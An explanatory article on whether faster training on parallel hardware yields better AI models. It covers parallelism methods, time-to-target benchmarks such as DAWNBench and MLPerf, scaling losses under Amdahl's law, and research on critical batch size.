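# Does Faster Training on Parallel Hardware Produce Better AI Models?

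## How a network is trained, and why speed and quality are different things

Parallel hardware means chips, or clusters of chips, that do many calculations at once. Developers train almost all large neural networks on it, mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), because the arithmetic of training divides well among many chips. More chips can therefore finish a training run sooner. The quality of the finished model depends on its size, data and design, which can all stay the same when a run takes one week instead of two. Anyone who forecasts AI progress from the growth of computing hardware, or who must decide whether a larger cluster is worth its price, needs to know how much a gain in speed improves the model.

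### What happens in a training step

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The parameters are stored in large tables, or matrices, which form layers. Each layer takes the output of the previous layer as its input.

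Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which is the model's average prediction error. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. For example, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports a final loss of 2.03 for a 2-billion-parameter model at Argonne National Laboratory, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13% for the correct token. Model quality is broader than loss and also includes scores on tasks such as answering questions or writing code.

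The loss falls through a long series of training steps, each of which updates the parameters once:

1. The training program draws a batch, i.e. a portion of the training data. Its size in tokens is the batch size.
2. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the layers from first to last, and the program compares the predictions with the real text to get the loss.
3. In the backward pass, the program works from the last layer back to the first and calculates the gradient. For every parameter, the gradient gives the direction and the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly.
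4. The program moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, give the update rule for the basic method, stochastic gradient descent. Without an optional penalty term, it is:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × average over the batch of ∇ℓ(θ(old); z)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, z for one example in the batch, ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss on that example, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Developers of large models use more elaborate rules, but these keep the two features of the formula that matter for speed. First, the average has a separate term for each example, and each term can be computed without the others. Second, computing any term requires θ(old), which is not available until the previous step ends.

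### What chips can do at once, and what must wait

The most obvious source of parallel work is the examples in a batch. Matrix multiplication is another. Each number in the resulting matrix is a separate sum of products, so several chips can each compute a different part of it. Some networks also have layers with several groups of parameters, called experts, that can work simultaneously. A small routing calculation sends each token to one or a few of them.

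A network's layers and training steps must run in order. Layer 2 cannot start on a token until layer 1 has produced its output for that token, and the backward pass has the same constraint in reverse. An 80-layer network needs 80 layer calculations forward and 80 back, one after another, before each parameter update, and the next step starts from the updated values. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, identify these two serial dependencies, between layers and between batches, as the key obstacle to ever larger training runs.

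Engineers can divide the work among chips in four basic ways, and Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes what the chips must exchange in each.

**Data parallelism** gives each chip, or group of chips, a copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The copies run the forward and backward passes independently, then average their gradients before the update. This needs little communication but a lot of memory. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online book by Google DeepMind researchers, counts about 10 bytes per parameter for a common training method, which limits a chip with 96 GB of memory to roughly 9 billion parameters. A widely used variant avoids the duplication by storing only a fraction of the model on each chip and fetching the rest as needed.

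**Tensor parallelism** splits the matrices within a layer across several chips. The chips must combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications, so engineers usually use it only within small groups of chips with very fast links.

**Pipeline parallelism** puts successive layers on different chips. If a batch went through in one piece, only one chip would work at a time. Engineers therefore split the batch into micro-batches, so that later layers can process one micro-batch while earlier layers process the next. Each micro-batch still passes through the layers in order.

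**Expert parallelism** places different experts on different chips. It applies only to networks that have experts, and the chips must communicate in every layer that contains experts, to send the tokens out and merge the results.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the list is complete for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. A single multiplication can be split only along the batch (data parallelism) or along the dimensions of the layer (tensor parallelism). Any other method must assign different multiplications to different chips, either along the depth of the network (pipeline parallelism) or across it (expert parallelism). In practice engineers combine the methods, and the number of chips needed is the product of the number of ways each method splits the work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, describes a configuration for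 the largest model that combines 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, for a total of 16,384 GPUs.

For a fixed batch, spreading the work across many chips changes only where the calculations happen. Apart from rounding errors, the parameters at the end of the step are the same as those a single chip would have produced more slowly. Meta's engineers relied on this when they compared the training loss between different parallel set-ups to find and fix numerical faults.

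### The argument and its missing premise

The case for expecting better models from faster hardware can be put in three statements:

1. Training consists mostly of arithmetic that many chips can do at the same time.
2. More parallel hardware therefore shortens training.
3. Models therefore improve.

*Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks* (Shallue and Dahl, 2019) comes close to claiming that parallel hardware produces better models by speeding up training. It says that faster training "has directly resulted in dramatic improvements to model quality" because it let researchers process more training data and try new ideas more rapidly. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) makes a similar claim about the future, saying that faster training "makes more powerful models possible" and speeds up research.

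Even the step from statement 1 to statement 2 needs some care, because knowing that most of the arithmetic is parallel doesn't tell us how much extra chips can shorten training. Shallue, Lee and colleagues point out that training time is the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step. Extra chips can shorten each step by dividing the same batch more finely, until communication between chips and the need to compute layers in order limit the gain. They can also process a larger batch in each step to reduce the number of steps, but this works only up to a point known as the critical batch size.

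The step from 2 to 3 has a different kind of gap. It assumes that someone uses the saved time for something that improves the model. Suppose a laboratory repeats last year's training run, with the same model, data and batch size, on a cluster that is twice as fast. It gets a model of the same quality in half the time. Shallue and Dahl's "directly" is therefore too strong, even on their own account, because both of the routes they name require a decision to do something further with the time. The word also comes from an introductory remark, and their experiments measured how many steps a network needs to reach a fixed error, which is a question about speed.

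There is good reason to think that developers usually use faster hardware to train better models. According to Shallue, Lee and colleagues, the best models for many important problems are still improving when training stops, because practitioners cannot wait any longer. Epoch AI notes that the original Transformer, the 2017 network whose design most language models now follow, trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours, whereas the largest Llama 3.1 model took around 16,000 GPUs and about two months. Hardware became much faster between the two, and developers used it to train far larger models for longer instead of training the old ones in minutes.

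However, a good part of that growth came from spending more on chips. A 2018 OpenAI analysis found that the compute used for the largest results had grown roughly tenfold each year. It attributed this primarily to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and only partly to faster chips. A forecaster who attributed the whole increase to hardware speed would mistake higher spending for technical progress.

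### Three uses of a speedup

What happens to quality depends on which of three things a developer does with the speedup.

A speedup can be used to train a model of the same quality sooner or more cheaply. If the speedup comes from additional chips and scaling is perfect, the cost stays the same. In OpenAI's example, twice as many chips run for half as long. If the speedup comes from faster chips at the same price, the run also becomes cheaper. Either can be worth having, e.g. for a model that needs frequent retraining on new data. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* shows how large a saving can be when performance is deliberately held constant. Better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, by a factor of 44.

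The developer can also use the extra throughput for **a larger training run in the same time**, with more parameters, more data or both. This is the most direct way to turn speed into quality, and it often works. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) found in *LLaMA* that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens, although earlier advice was to train a 10-billion-parameter model on only 200 billion. Developers can estimate the gain from a larger run with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data or compute. The cost also differs from the previous case, because running ten times as many chips for the same number of days takes ten times the chip-hours.

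Researchers can also use the time saved by faster training to test new designs, data mixtures and settings, then apply what they learn to the next model. The gain is less certain, since a trial may find nothing, but it can be considerable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes training more than 400 models of different sizes to find out how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. The researchers then built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Since the compute budget was the same, the improvement came from what the researchers had learned beforehand.

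Faster hardware can allow a larger training run, more small trials, or a lower bill, but these uses compete for the same chips. A laboratory that commits its new cluster to one very large run cannot also use it for small trials, and a company that uses the speedup to cut its bill has none left to improve the model. Hardware that is ten times faster can therefore lead to a model that is much better or one that is exactly as good as before.

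### A training run in numbers

One example can put figures on these choices, using Chinchilla's size and amount of data with a cluster of 1,000 chips.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Model size | 70 billion parameters |
| Training data | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens |
| Cluster | 1,000 chips |
| Useful speed of each chip | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second |
| Training steps | 350,000 |
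| Total compute | about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Training time | about 17 days |

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The last three rows follow from the others. Dividing 1.4 trillion tokens by 4 million gives 350,000 steps. For the total compute, Hoffmann and colleagues use the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 comes from the passes described above. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass, which adds 4. The total is therefore 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The cluster does 4 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second, so the run takes about 1.47 million seconds, or 4.2 seconds per step. This estimate leaves out interruptions and some smaller calculations inside the network.

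The word "useful" matters because chips rarely reach their rated speed in training. Meta measured 400 trillion FLOP per second on each of 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 41% of the chip's peak, and the example uses that speed. The example also resembles a real run. Touvron and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, in batches of 4 million, and report that it took about 21 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs. A run of this size is small by the standards of the largest models. The biggest Llama 3 model had a compute budget about 65 times as large.

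Now the cluster grows tenfold, to 10,000 chips of the same kind. If the batch stays at 4 million tokens, there are only 400 tokens per chip in each step, down from 4,000, and the chips have to exchange results far more often relative to the arithmetic they do. If the batch grows to 40 million tokens, each chip has as much work per step as before, but the 1.4 trillion tokens allow only 35,000 parameter updates, and the model may need more than that to reach the same loss.

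## Measure the speedup by time to a fixed quality

A supplier could truthfully call the 10,000-chip cluster ten times faster, because its peak FLOP per second is ten times higher. That doesn't mean the 70-billion-parameter model will be ready in a tenth of the time. What a developer needs to know is the time to target quality, i.e. the clock time a run takes to reach a stated score or loss. The training speedup is the factor by which that time falls. For a language model, it depends on two quantities:

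time to target quality = tokens needed to reach the target ÷ tokens processed per second

In the example, the model needs 1.4 trillion tokens and the 1,000 chips have a throughput of about 950,000 tokens per second, so training takes 17 days. Throughput can rise by less than the peak speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting. The number of tokens needed can also rise, because several of the methods that raise throughput make each token less useful. If the larger cluster processed ten times as many tokens per second but the model needed 25% more of them, the training speedup would be 8. If the new method kept the model from ever reaching the target, there would be no speedup.

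Time per epoch, the time taken for one complete pass through the training data, has the same weakness. Developers of image models, who make many passes, long used it to compare systems. Halving the time per epoch doesn't shorten training if the model then needs twice as many epochs to reach the same quality.

### Why higher throughput may not bring the target closer

Large batches raise throughput by keeping more chips busy. But once a batch is big enough to give a reliable gradient, further examples add little to the update, and the chips process more data for the same progress. The server maker HPE gives an example in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of statements by companies that took part in an industry speed test. HPE needed 475 minutes to train Llama 3.1 405B for the test on a single rack of NVIDIA GPUs. On the same hardware,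 its engineers then cut the time to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up, the opening steps in which they keep the learning rate low. When they also reduced the batch size, the time fell to 50 minutes. The gain from the shorter warm-up is a poor guide to real training, because warm-up takes up much of a short test and hardly any of a run with 350,000 steps. The further threefold gain is better evidence that training can get faster without higher throughput, because it came with smaller batches, which normally don't raise throughput.

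Batches can still grow a long way without harm if the other settings change with them. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Goyal and colleagues at Facebook trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, in one hour on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled images. They used 256 GPUs instead of 8, and batches of 8,192 images instead of 256. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, so that each update moved the parameters further, and added a warm-up because such large moves made the early steps unstable. The classifier went through the images as many times as before, with 1/32 as many updates. Its error rate was 23.7%, against 23.6% with small batches, which is within the usual variation between runs. Throughput per GPU fell by only about 10%, so 32 times the GPUs produced a classifier of about the same quality roughly 29 times faster. With much larger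 batches, the error rose.

Lower numerical precision is another way to raise throughput. Chips can represent each number with 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and with fewer bits they do more operations per second and move less data. But fewer bits also mean coarser rounding. Sixteen bits can distinguish about 65,000 values and 4 bits only 16, so small gradients may round to zero and leave the parameters unchanged. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) reports that simply switching to 16 bits stopped models from learning properly, but that a technique called loss scaling solved the problem. Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a constant to make the gradients large enough to represent, then divides the gradients by the same constant before the update. The paper also reports that training with 8 bits generally failed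 with the methods of the time, so a chip's peak 8-bit speed, even if accurate, was of little use to anyone training a model in 2018.

Chips also lose time waiting for one another at the end of each step. Engineers can avoid this with asynchronous training, in which each chip sends its gradient as soon as it is ready and continues. But other chips may have changed the parameters in the meantime. The gradient is then stale, because it gives the best direction from the old parameters rather than the current ones. The model gets more updates per second, but each one helps less, which Coleman and colleagues describe as a loss of data efficiency.

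All three methods can raise throughput while increasing the number of tokens or epochs a model needs to reach the target quality. Falling utilisation instead widens the gap between peak speed and throughput. A cluster with twice the peak speed processes no more tokens per second if its chips are busy only half as much of the time.

### What DAWNBench found in 2018

Most earlier comparisons of training systems had measured only throughput. DAWNBench, a competition that Stanford researchers ran from November 2017 to April 2018, was the first comparison with many entrants to rank systems by time to a fixed accuracy. Entrants, including Google, Intel and the teaching and research group fast.ai, could change the hardware, the software, the training method and the design of the network. For ImageNet, the clock stopped when the correct label was among the model's five best guesses for 93% of the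 validation images, which entrants could not use for training. In April 2018 the best entries took less than 30 minutes, and later submissions cut this to less than 3 minutes.

Such a ranking could mislead if entrants reported only their luckiest run, or if they had tuned their models to the validation images. Coleman and colleagues tested for both. They reran seven leading ImageNet entries several times and found that the spread between runs was at most about 12% of the average time, small enough to tell a system from one twice as fast. However, one entry reached the target in only four of five runs and another in only three. To test the fast models on new images, they collected and labelled 2,864 photographs from Flickr. The models did about as well on these as a standard ResNet-50 not tuned for speed. An earlier post, Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark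 for Deep Learning*, reports that a fast model adapted to three other image tasks did 1.87% worse at telling bird species apart and nearly the same on the other two.

A speedup measured at an easy target may disappear at the quality a developer wants. Stanford DAWN compared ResNet models whose training schedules were tuned to reach 91% or 92% accuracy as quickly as possible, and found that this tuning can prevent a model from reaching a higher accuracy later.

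The analysis also found that the fastest systems ran well below their peak speeds. Some GPU entries ran at a tenth of the peak, while Google's TPUs reached 45% on ResNet-50 and 31% on AmoebaNet, a network designed by automated search. Entries that used many machines could spend more than half their time on communication. The gain from extra chips also depended on the network. ResNet-50 could make good use of more chips than AmoebaNet because it could reach the target with batches twice as large.

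### What the 2026 MLPerf rounds measured

The DAWNBench team then helped companies and other universities set up MLPerf, now the industry's standard test. MLCommons, a consortium, runs it and publishes the rules in *Benchmark Suite Results*. Each benchmark has a fixed dataset and quality target, and in the Closed division, which is meant for comparing hardware and software, everyone must train the same model. The result is the clock time taken to reach the target. Because times vary by chance, MLCommons drops the fastest and slowest of several runs and averages the rest, which still leaves an uncertainty of roughly 5% (2.5% for image benchmarks).

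The latest round, version 6.1, came out on 16 November 2026 with seven benchmarks. The largest is DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips appeared for the first time, alongside GB300 systems from the previous generation. The table combines results from that round with those the cloud company CoreWeave submitted to version 6.0 in June.

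| Round | Chip generation | GPUs | Minutes to target, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | GB300 | 2,048 | 5.54 |
| 6.0 | GB300 | 4,096 | 3.09 |
| 6.0 | GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 |
| 6.1 | GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 |
| 6.1 | Vera Rubin | 256 | about 16 |
| 6.1 | Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 |

The chip generation's effect is clearest at 1,024 GPUs, where Vera Rubin took 4.14 minutes and GB300 took 8.03, a speedup of 1.9 times. This was the largest speedup in the comparison that NVIDIA (2026) published. The new chips were 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on four of the other benchmarks and 1.4 times as fast on the remaining two, so the headline figure of "up to 2x" does not apply to all kinds of training. Software also improves between rounds. The cloud provider Lambda cut its best time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 14.25 to 11.59 minutes and credited both hardware and software.

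The speedup from adding chips depends on how many there are already. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs made training almost four times as fast, an efficiency of about 97%. CoreWeave also quadrupled its GPUs, from 2,048 to 8,192, but this made training only 2.7 times as fast. The company calls this "near-linear", although the first doubling gave a speedup of 1.8 and the second only 1.5. The published times don't show how much of the shortfall came from idle chips and how much from a need for more tokens, since submitters can adjust settings such as the batch size to suit their cluster. Time to target includes both effects, so it measures the total speedup, which is what matters to a buyer.

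The same rounds show how far low-precision training has come since 2018. Cisco and Dell trained with 8-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA chips, while AMD and others used 4-bit formats. AMD reports that its chips became 3.5 times as fast at adapting a finished 70-billion-parameter model between its first submission, in version 5.0, and version 6.0. It also switched to a newer chip and from 8 to 4 bits between those versions, so the speedup can't be credited to either change alone. According to MLCommons (2026), submitters to version 6.0 used several 4-bit methods, all of which had to meet the accuracy threshold. The measured times are much better evidence than throughput figures, because rounding errors that slowed learning would have lengthened them.

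MLPerf results are still evidence about short runs. NVIDIA reports that its record speed for training DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 systems is 1,648 trillion FLOP per second per GPU. Even at that speed, 8,192 GPUs could do only about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in CoreWeave's 2.02 minutes, less than 0.3% of the compute in the 17-day example. MLCommons says that another of its benchmarks, GPT-OSS 20B, covers a "representative sliver" of a full training run. The quality targets are modest too. For Llama 3.1 405B, the target in version 5.0 was a loss of 5.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.4% for the correct token. The 2-billion-parameter model at Argonne finished with about 13%. The two used different data, so the comparison is rough, but a model that meets the MLPerf target is clearly far from fully trained. A 4-bit method that passes the test could still fall behind later in a long run,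 when the remaining improvements are smaller.

A benchmark of this kind cannot show that faster hardware makes better models, because its rules hold quality constant. A system gets a better result for reaching the target in half the time, but not for training a better model in the same time. MLPerf's accuracy target for ImageNet rose from 74.9% in the first version in 2018 to 75.9% in version 4.1 because the rules changed. Koparkar writes that efficient clusters help "developers build more intelligent models while cutting training times", but MLPerf measures only the training times.

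### How returns fall as chips are added

MLPerf entries come from companies that tune their systems for the test. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured scaling under more ordinary conditions in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*. They trained Llama models on up to 2,048 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, using the variant of data parallelism in which chips fetch parameters from one another.

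In one experiment, they gave every GPU two text passages of 4,096 tokens each per step, so the batch grew as they added GPUs. Up to 128 GPUs, the chips could do most of their fetching during the arithmetic and lost little time. Beyond that, fetching took longer than the arithmetic, and the chips had to wait. Between 128 and 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, so 16 times as many chips processed only about 10 times as many tokens per second. Each chip still drew almost as much power (620 watts, down from 658), so each token took about 50% more energy. The tenfold increase is only in throughput. The experiment timed 50 steps per set-up and did not test whether a model would learn as much from each token when the batch grew from about 1 million to 17 million tokens.

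The researchers also kept the batch fixed at 32 passages while increasing the number of GPUs from 16 to 256, as a developer might do to finish a given run sooner. Although they chose the best way of dividing the work for each number of GPUs, utilisation fell from 40% to less than 15%, so 16 times as many GPUs gave a speedup of less than 6. This is a severe test, because a batch of 32 passages is tiny by current standards. But utilisation still fell by more than 30% when the team trained models of 7 and 70 billion parameters on 512 to 2,048 GPUs.

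Better engineering recovers part of the loss. Fernandez and colleagues found that splitting the model among chips raised throughput on 256 GPUs because fewer chips then had to exchange parameters with one another. Engineers had often avoided this method because they thought it lowered utilisation. Faster networks also help, and the researchers warned that faster chips would bring little improvement without them. Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. NVIDIA credits the 97% efficiency of its Vera Rubin system partly to links that carry 3.6 terabytes per second to and from each GPU. Cisco, using its own network equipment, reports a speedup of 1.5 to 1.6 from doubling the number of GPUs, which is 76% to 80% efficiency. For Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA's best time fell from 10 minutes on 5,120 GPUs in November 2025 to 7.07 minutes on 8,192 the following June. That is a speedup of 1.4 from 1.6 times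 as many GPUs, including any gains from seven months of software work.

The newest models may make the problem harder. In a mixture-of-experts network, each token passes through only a few experts, so the chips have less arithmetic per token to do while they exchange data. NVIDIA says communication increasingly determines how well such models scale across thousands of GPUs.

A simple formula shows why even a small amount of undivided work matters. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967, and it now bears his name. Suppose a share s of a run's present time goes on work that extra chips cannot shorten, such as starting the program or waiting for one calculation before beginning the next. With N times the chips, the other work takes 1/N of its former time, so:

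speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

If 2% of the run is serial and the cluster grows tenfold, the new time is 0.02 + 0.98 ÷ 10 = 0.118 of the old one, and the speedup is about 8.5. The 17-day run would take 2.0 days instead of 1.7. With 100 times the chips the speedup would be about 34, and no number of chips could take it past 50. The 2% is illustrative and was not measured on a real run.

Amdahl's law is also optimistic, because it assumes that the serial part always takes the same time, whereas communication usually takes longer as a cluster grows. The fall in CoreWeave's times from 5.54 to 3.09 minutes would fit a fixed part of 0.64 minutes, or about 12% of the time on 2,048 GPUs. The formula then predicts 1.87 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, but CoreWeave measured 2.02. A longer time than predicted is what one would expect if communication slowed the run, though three results from very short runs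 can't establish a rule.

A cluster ten times larger could speed up training of the 70-billion-parameter model by much less than 8.5 times. Fernandez and colleagues saw utilisation fall below 15% when each GPU had 512 tokens per step, and with an unchanged batch each of the 10,000 chips would have only 400. Their result corresponds to a serial share of at least 11% in Amdahl's formula. At 11%, ten times the chips would give a speedup of about 5, and the run would take almost three and a half days. A larger model on a newer network should do better, since it has more arithmetic to do while the chips communicate. If the developer instead lets the batch grow with the cluster, as Goyal and colleagues did, the speedup depends on whether the model still learns as much from each token.

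## Find how large a batch the training run can use

When the batch grows with the cluster, for example from 4 million to 40 million tokens, the run finishes ten times sooner only if it needs a tenth as many steps. Beyond the critical batch size, larger batches save fewer and fewer steps, which limits how many chips data parallelism can use efficiently.

### Why a larger batch stops helping

The gradient a developer would like to follow is the average over all the text from which the training data come. A batch gives only an estimate of it, in the way that an opinion poll estimates the views of a country. Going from 100 respondents to 1,000 improves a poll a great deal, but going from 100,000 to a million barely changes the result. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this idea into a formula, in four steps:

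1. Let G be the true gradient and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the gradients of single examples scatter around G. The average over a random batch of B examples has the expected value G and the covariance Σ/B. A batch ten times larger therefore has a tenth of the variance.

2. The training program moves the parameters against the estimated gradient by a step size ε. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the current parameters, the expected loss after the move is L − ε|G|² + ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B). H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term with |G|² is the progress, and the terms with ε² are the cost of overshooting. Only the noise term, tr(HΣ)/B, shrinks as the batch grows.

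3. Progress grows in proportion to ε but overshooting grows with its square, so there is a best step size, ε = |G|² ÷ (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B). With less noise, the program can safely take a larger step.

4. Putting this ε back into the expected loss gives the most that one training step can achieve: gain per step = maximum gain ÷ (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) ÷ GᵀHG.

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. If the batch size is a hundredth of B_noise, a step achieves about 1% of the maximum gain, and doubling the batch almost doubles the gain. If the batch size equals B_noise, a step achieves half the maximum. At ten times B_noise, a step achieves 91%, and a larger batch can increase the gain by at most a tenth.

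The Hessian of a large network is too big to compute, so McCandlish and colleagues mostly used a simpler measure, tr(Σ)/|G|². It equals B_noise only if the loss curves equally in all directions, an assumption they call unrealistic. The simpler formula helps explain why the noise scale rises during training. At the start, almost every example pushes the parameters the same way, and G is large. Once the model has learned what the examples have in common, G shrinks while the differences between examples remain.

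### What a larger batch costs over a whole run

Averaged over many steps, the same reasoning gives a tradeoff between steps and data:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of steps a run takes to reach a given loss, and E is the number of examples it processes, which for a language model means tokens. S_min is the smallest number of steps that could reach this loss, with an enormous batch. E_min is the smallest number of tokens that could reach it, with a tiny batch. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as B_crit = E_min/S_min. Because E = B × S, the tradeoff also has a more convenient form:

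S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

A run at the critical batch size therefore takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has a critical batch size of 16 million tokens. With batches of 4 million, it needs 1.4 trillion tokens, which is 1.25 times E_min, so E_min is 1.12 trillion tokens and S_min is 70,000 steps. With batches of 40 million, the run takes 98,000 steps instead of 350,000, about 3.6 times fewer. But it processes 3.92 trillion tokens, 2.8 times as many, and the developer has to find the extra text. If ten times as many chips keep each step at 4.2 seconds, the run finishes in 4.8 days instead of 17 but uses 2.8 times as many chip-hours.

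The batch does not have to grow as much as the cluster. The table shows four choices for the 10,000 chips, with speedups relative to the 17-day run. The last column is based on the same assumption as the earlier estimate from Amdahl's law, that 11% of the original step time stays fixed however many chips there are.

| Batch (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed | Tokens per chip per step | Speedup at constant utilisation | Speedup with 11% fixed |
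|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 350,000 | 1.40 trillion | 400 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 8 million | 210,000 | 1.68 trillion | 800 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| 16 million | 140,000 | 2.24 trillion | 1,600 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 40 million | 98,000 | 3.92 trillion | 4,000 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A batch of 8 million tokens works best here, and it needs only 20% more tokens in total. With a batch of 4 million, the chips sit idle for too much of each step, and with 40 million, they spend most of their time on tokens that add little. The figures depend on the assumed 16 million and 11%, but a developer with a much larger cluster will often do better to increase the batch size by a smaller factor than the number of chips.

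The derivation assumes a quadratic loss and the best step size at every step, and it accounts only for the effect of the next step. Real training violates these assumptions, so McCandlish and colleagues trained networks for images, language and games at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The tradeoff curve fitted most runs well, but the simple noise scale predicted the critical batch size only to within an order of magnitude. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2. It also typically grew tenfold or more during a run.

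### How much the limit varies between networks

Shallue and colleagues measured the effect of batch size without relying on a theory of noise. They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of a network, a dataset and a training algorithm. For each batch size they retuned the learning rate and related settings, then counted the steps needed to reach a fixed error on examples the network had not seen. In every workload, doubling the batch at first halved the number of steps, then reduced it by less, and eventually did not reduce it at all.

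The useful range of batch sizes differed greatly between workloads. The network and the training algorithm usually mattered more than the dataset, and wider networks could not always use larger batches. A developer therefore cannot apply the limit for one kind of network to another. The best learning rate did not follow any simple rule either. Shallue and colleagues found that raising it in proportion to the batch size, as Goyal and colleagues had done, fails for some networks and some batch sizes.

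They also found that the size of the dataset had no consistent effect. This is compatible with more recent work on language models, in which the amount of data matters most, because the two results concern different quantities. An image classifier makes many passes through its dataset, so the number of distinct images has little bearing on how long it trains. Language models are usually trained on each passage once, so more data means a longer run.

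### Whether large batches harm the finished model

A large batch could also produce a model that fits its training examples well but does badly on new ones, i.e. fails to generalise. The training loss does not reveal this problem. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, credit Keskar and colleagues with one of the first studies of it. Keskar's team found that training with large batches tends to end in sharp minima, where the loss is low but rises steeply if the parameters change a little, and that such models generalise worse. Hoffer and colleagues studied the same gap in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) and proposed longer training as the remedy.

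Shallue and colleagues found no evidence of a general rule that larger batches produce worse models. If there were such a rule, using ten times the chips could produce a worse model even after the training loss had reached its target. The team reviewed the methods of earlier studies and concluded that two choices, the training budget and the tuning, explain much of the disagreement among them. If every batch size gets the same number of epochs, a network trained with large batches gets fewer updates and may not have finished learning. A learning rate that suits small batches can also put large ones at a disadvantage.

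This is strong evidence that large batches need not harm a model, because it is based on many kinds of network and on their errors on unseen examples. But a developer who raises the batch size may still have to change other settings. Shallue and colleagues add that large batches may need more regularisation, meaning methods that discourage a network from memorising its training examples.

For language models, the danger of a large batch is mostly that the model gets too few updates. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a 610-million-parameter model on 12.1 billion tokens with different batch sizes. The loss on held-out text was 2.563 with batches of about 0.5 million tokens. With batches of 16.5 million it was much worse, at 2.891, but the model had also received only about 730 updates. A developer who wants to use the large batch has to train on more tokens, as the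 tradeoff formula implies.

### Longer runs can use larger batches

Developers tend to increase model size and data together, so it is hard to tell which of the two allows a larger batch. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* They trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text and counted the steps needed to reach a target loss at each batch size. In one set of runs, they increased the data in proportion to model size. In another, they trained models of different sizes towards the losses those models could reach with about 3 billion tokens. In a third, they trained a 302-million-parameter model for different lengths of time.

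When model and data grew together, the critical batch size rose with the 0.47th power of model size, so a model ten times larger could use batches almost three times larger. When the data stayed fixed, the exponent was only 0.087, and a model ten times larger could use batches only 22% larger. Training the same model for longer raised the critical batch size about as much as scaling both, so the increase came almost entirely from the data.

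Bergsma and colleagues independently reached nearly the same result as Zhang and colleagues, using a different dataset, longer passages and different training settings. They trained about 400 models with up to 3.3 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grew with the number of tokens to the power of 0.462, compared with 0.47 in Zhang and colleagues' fitted formula. Such similar exponents from different set-ups are good evidence that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, at least for models of this size.

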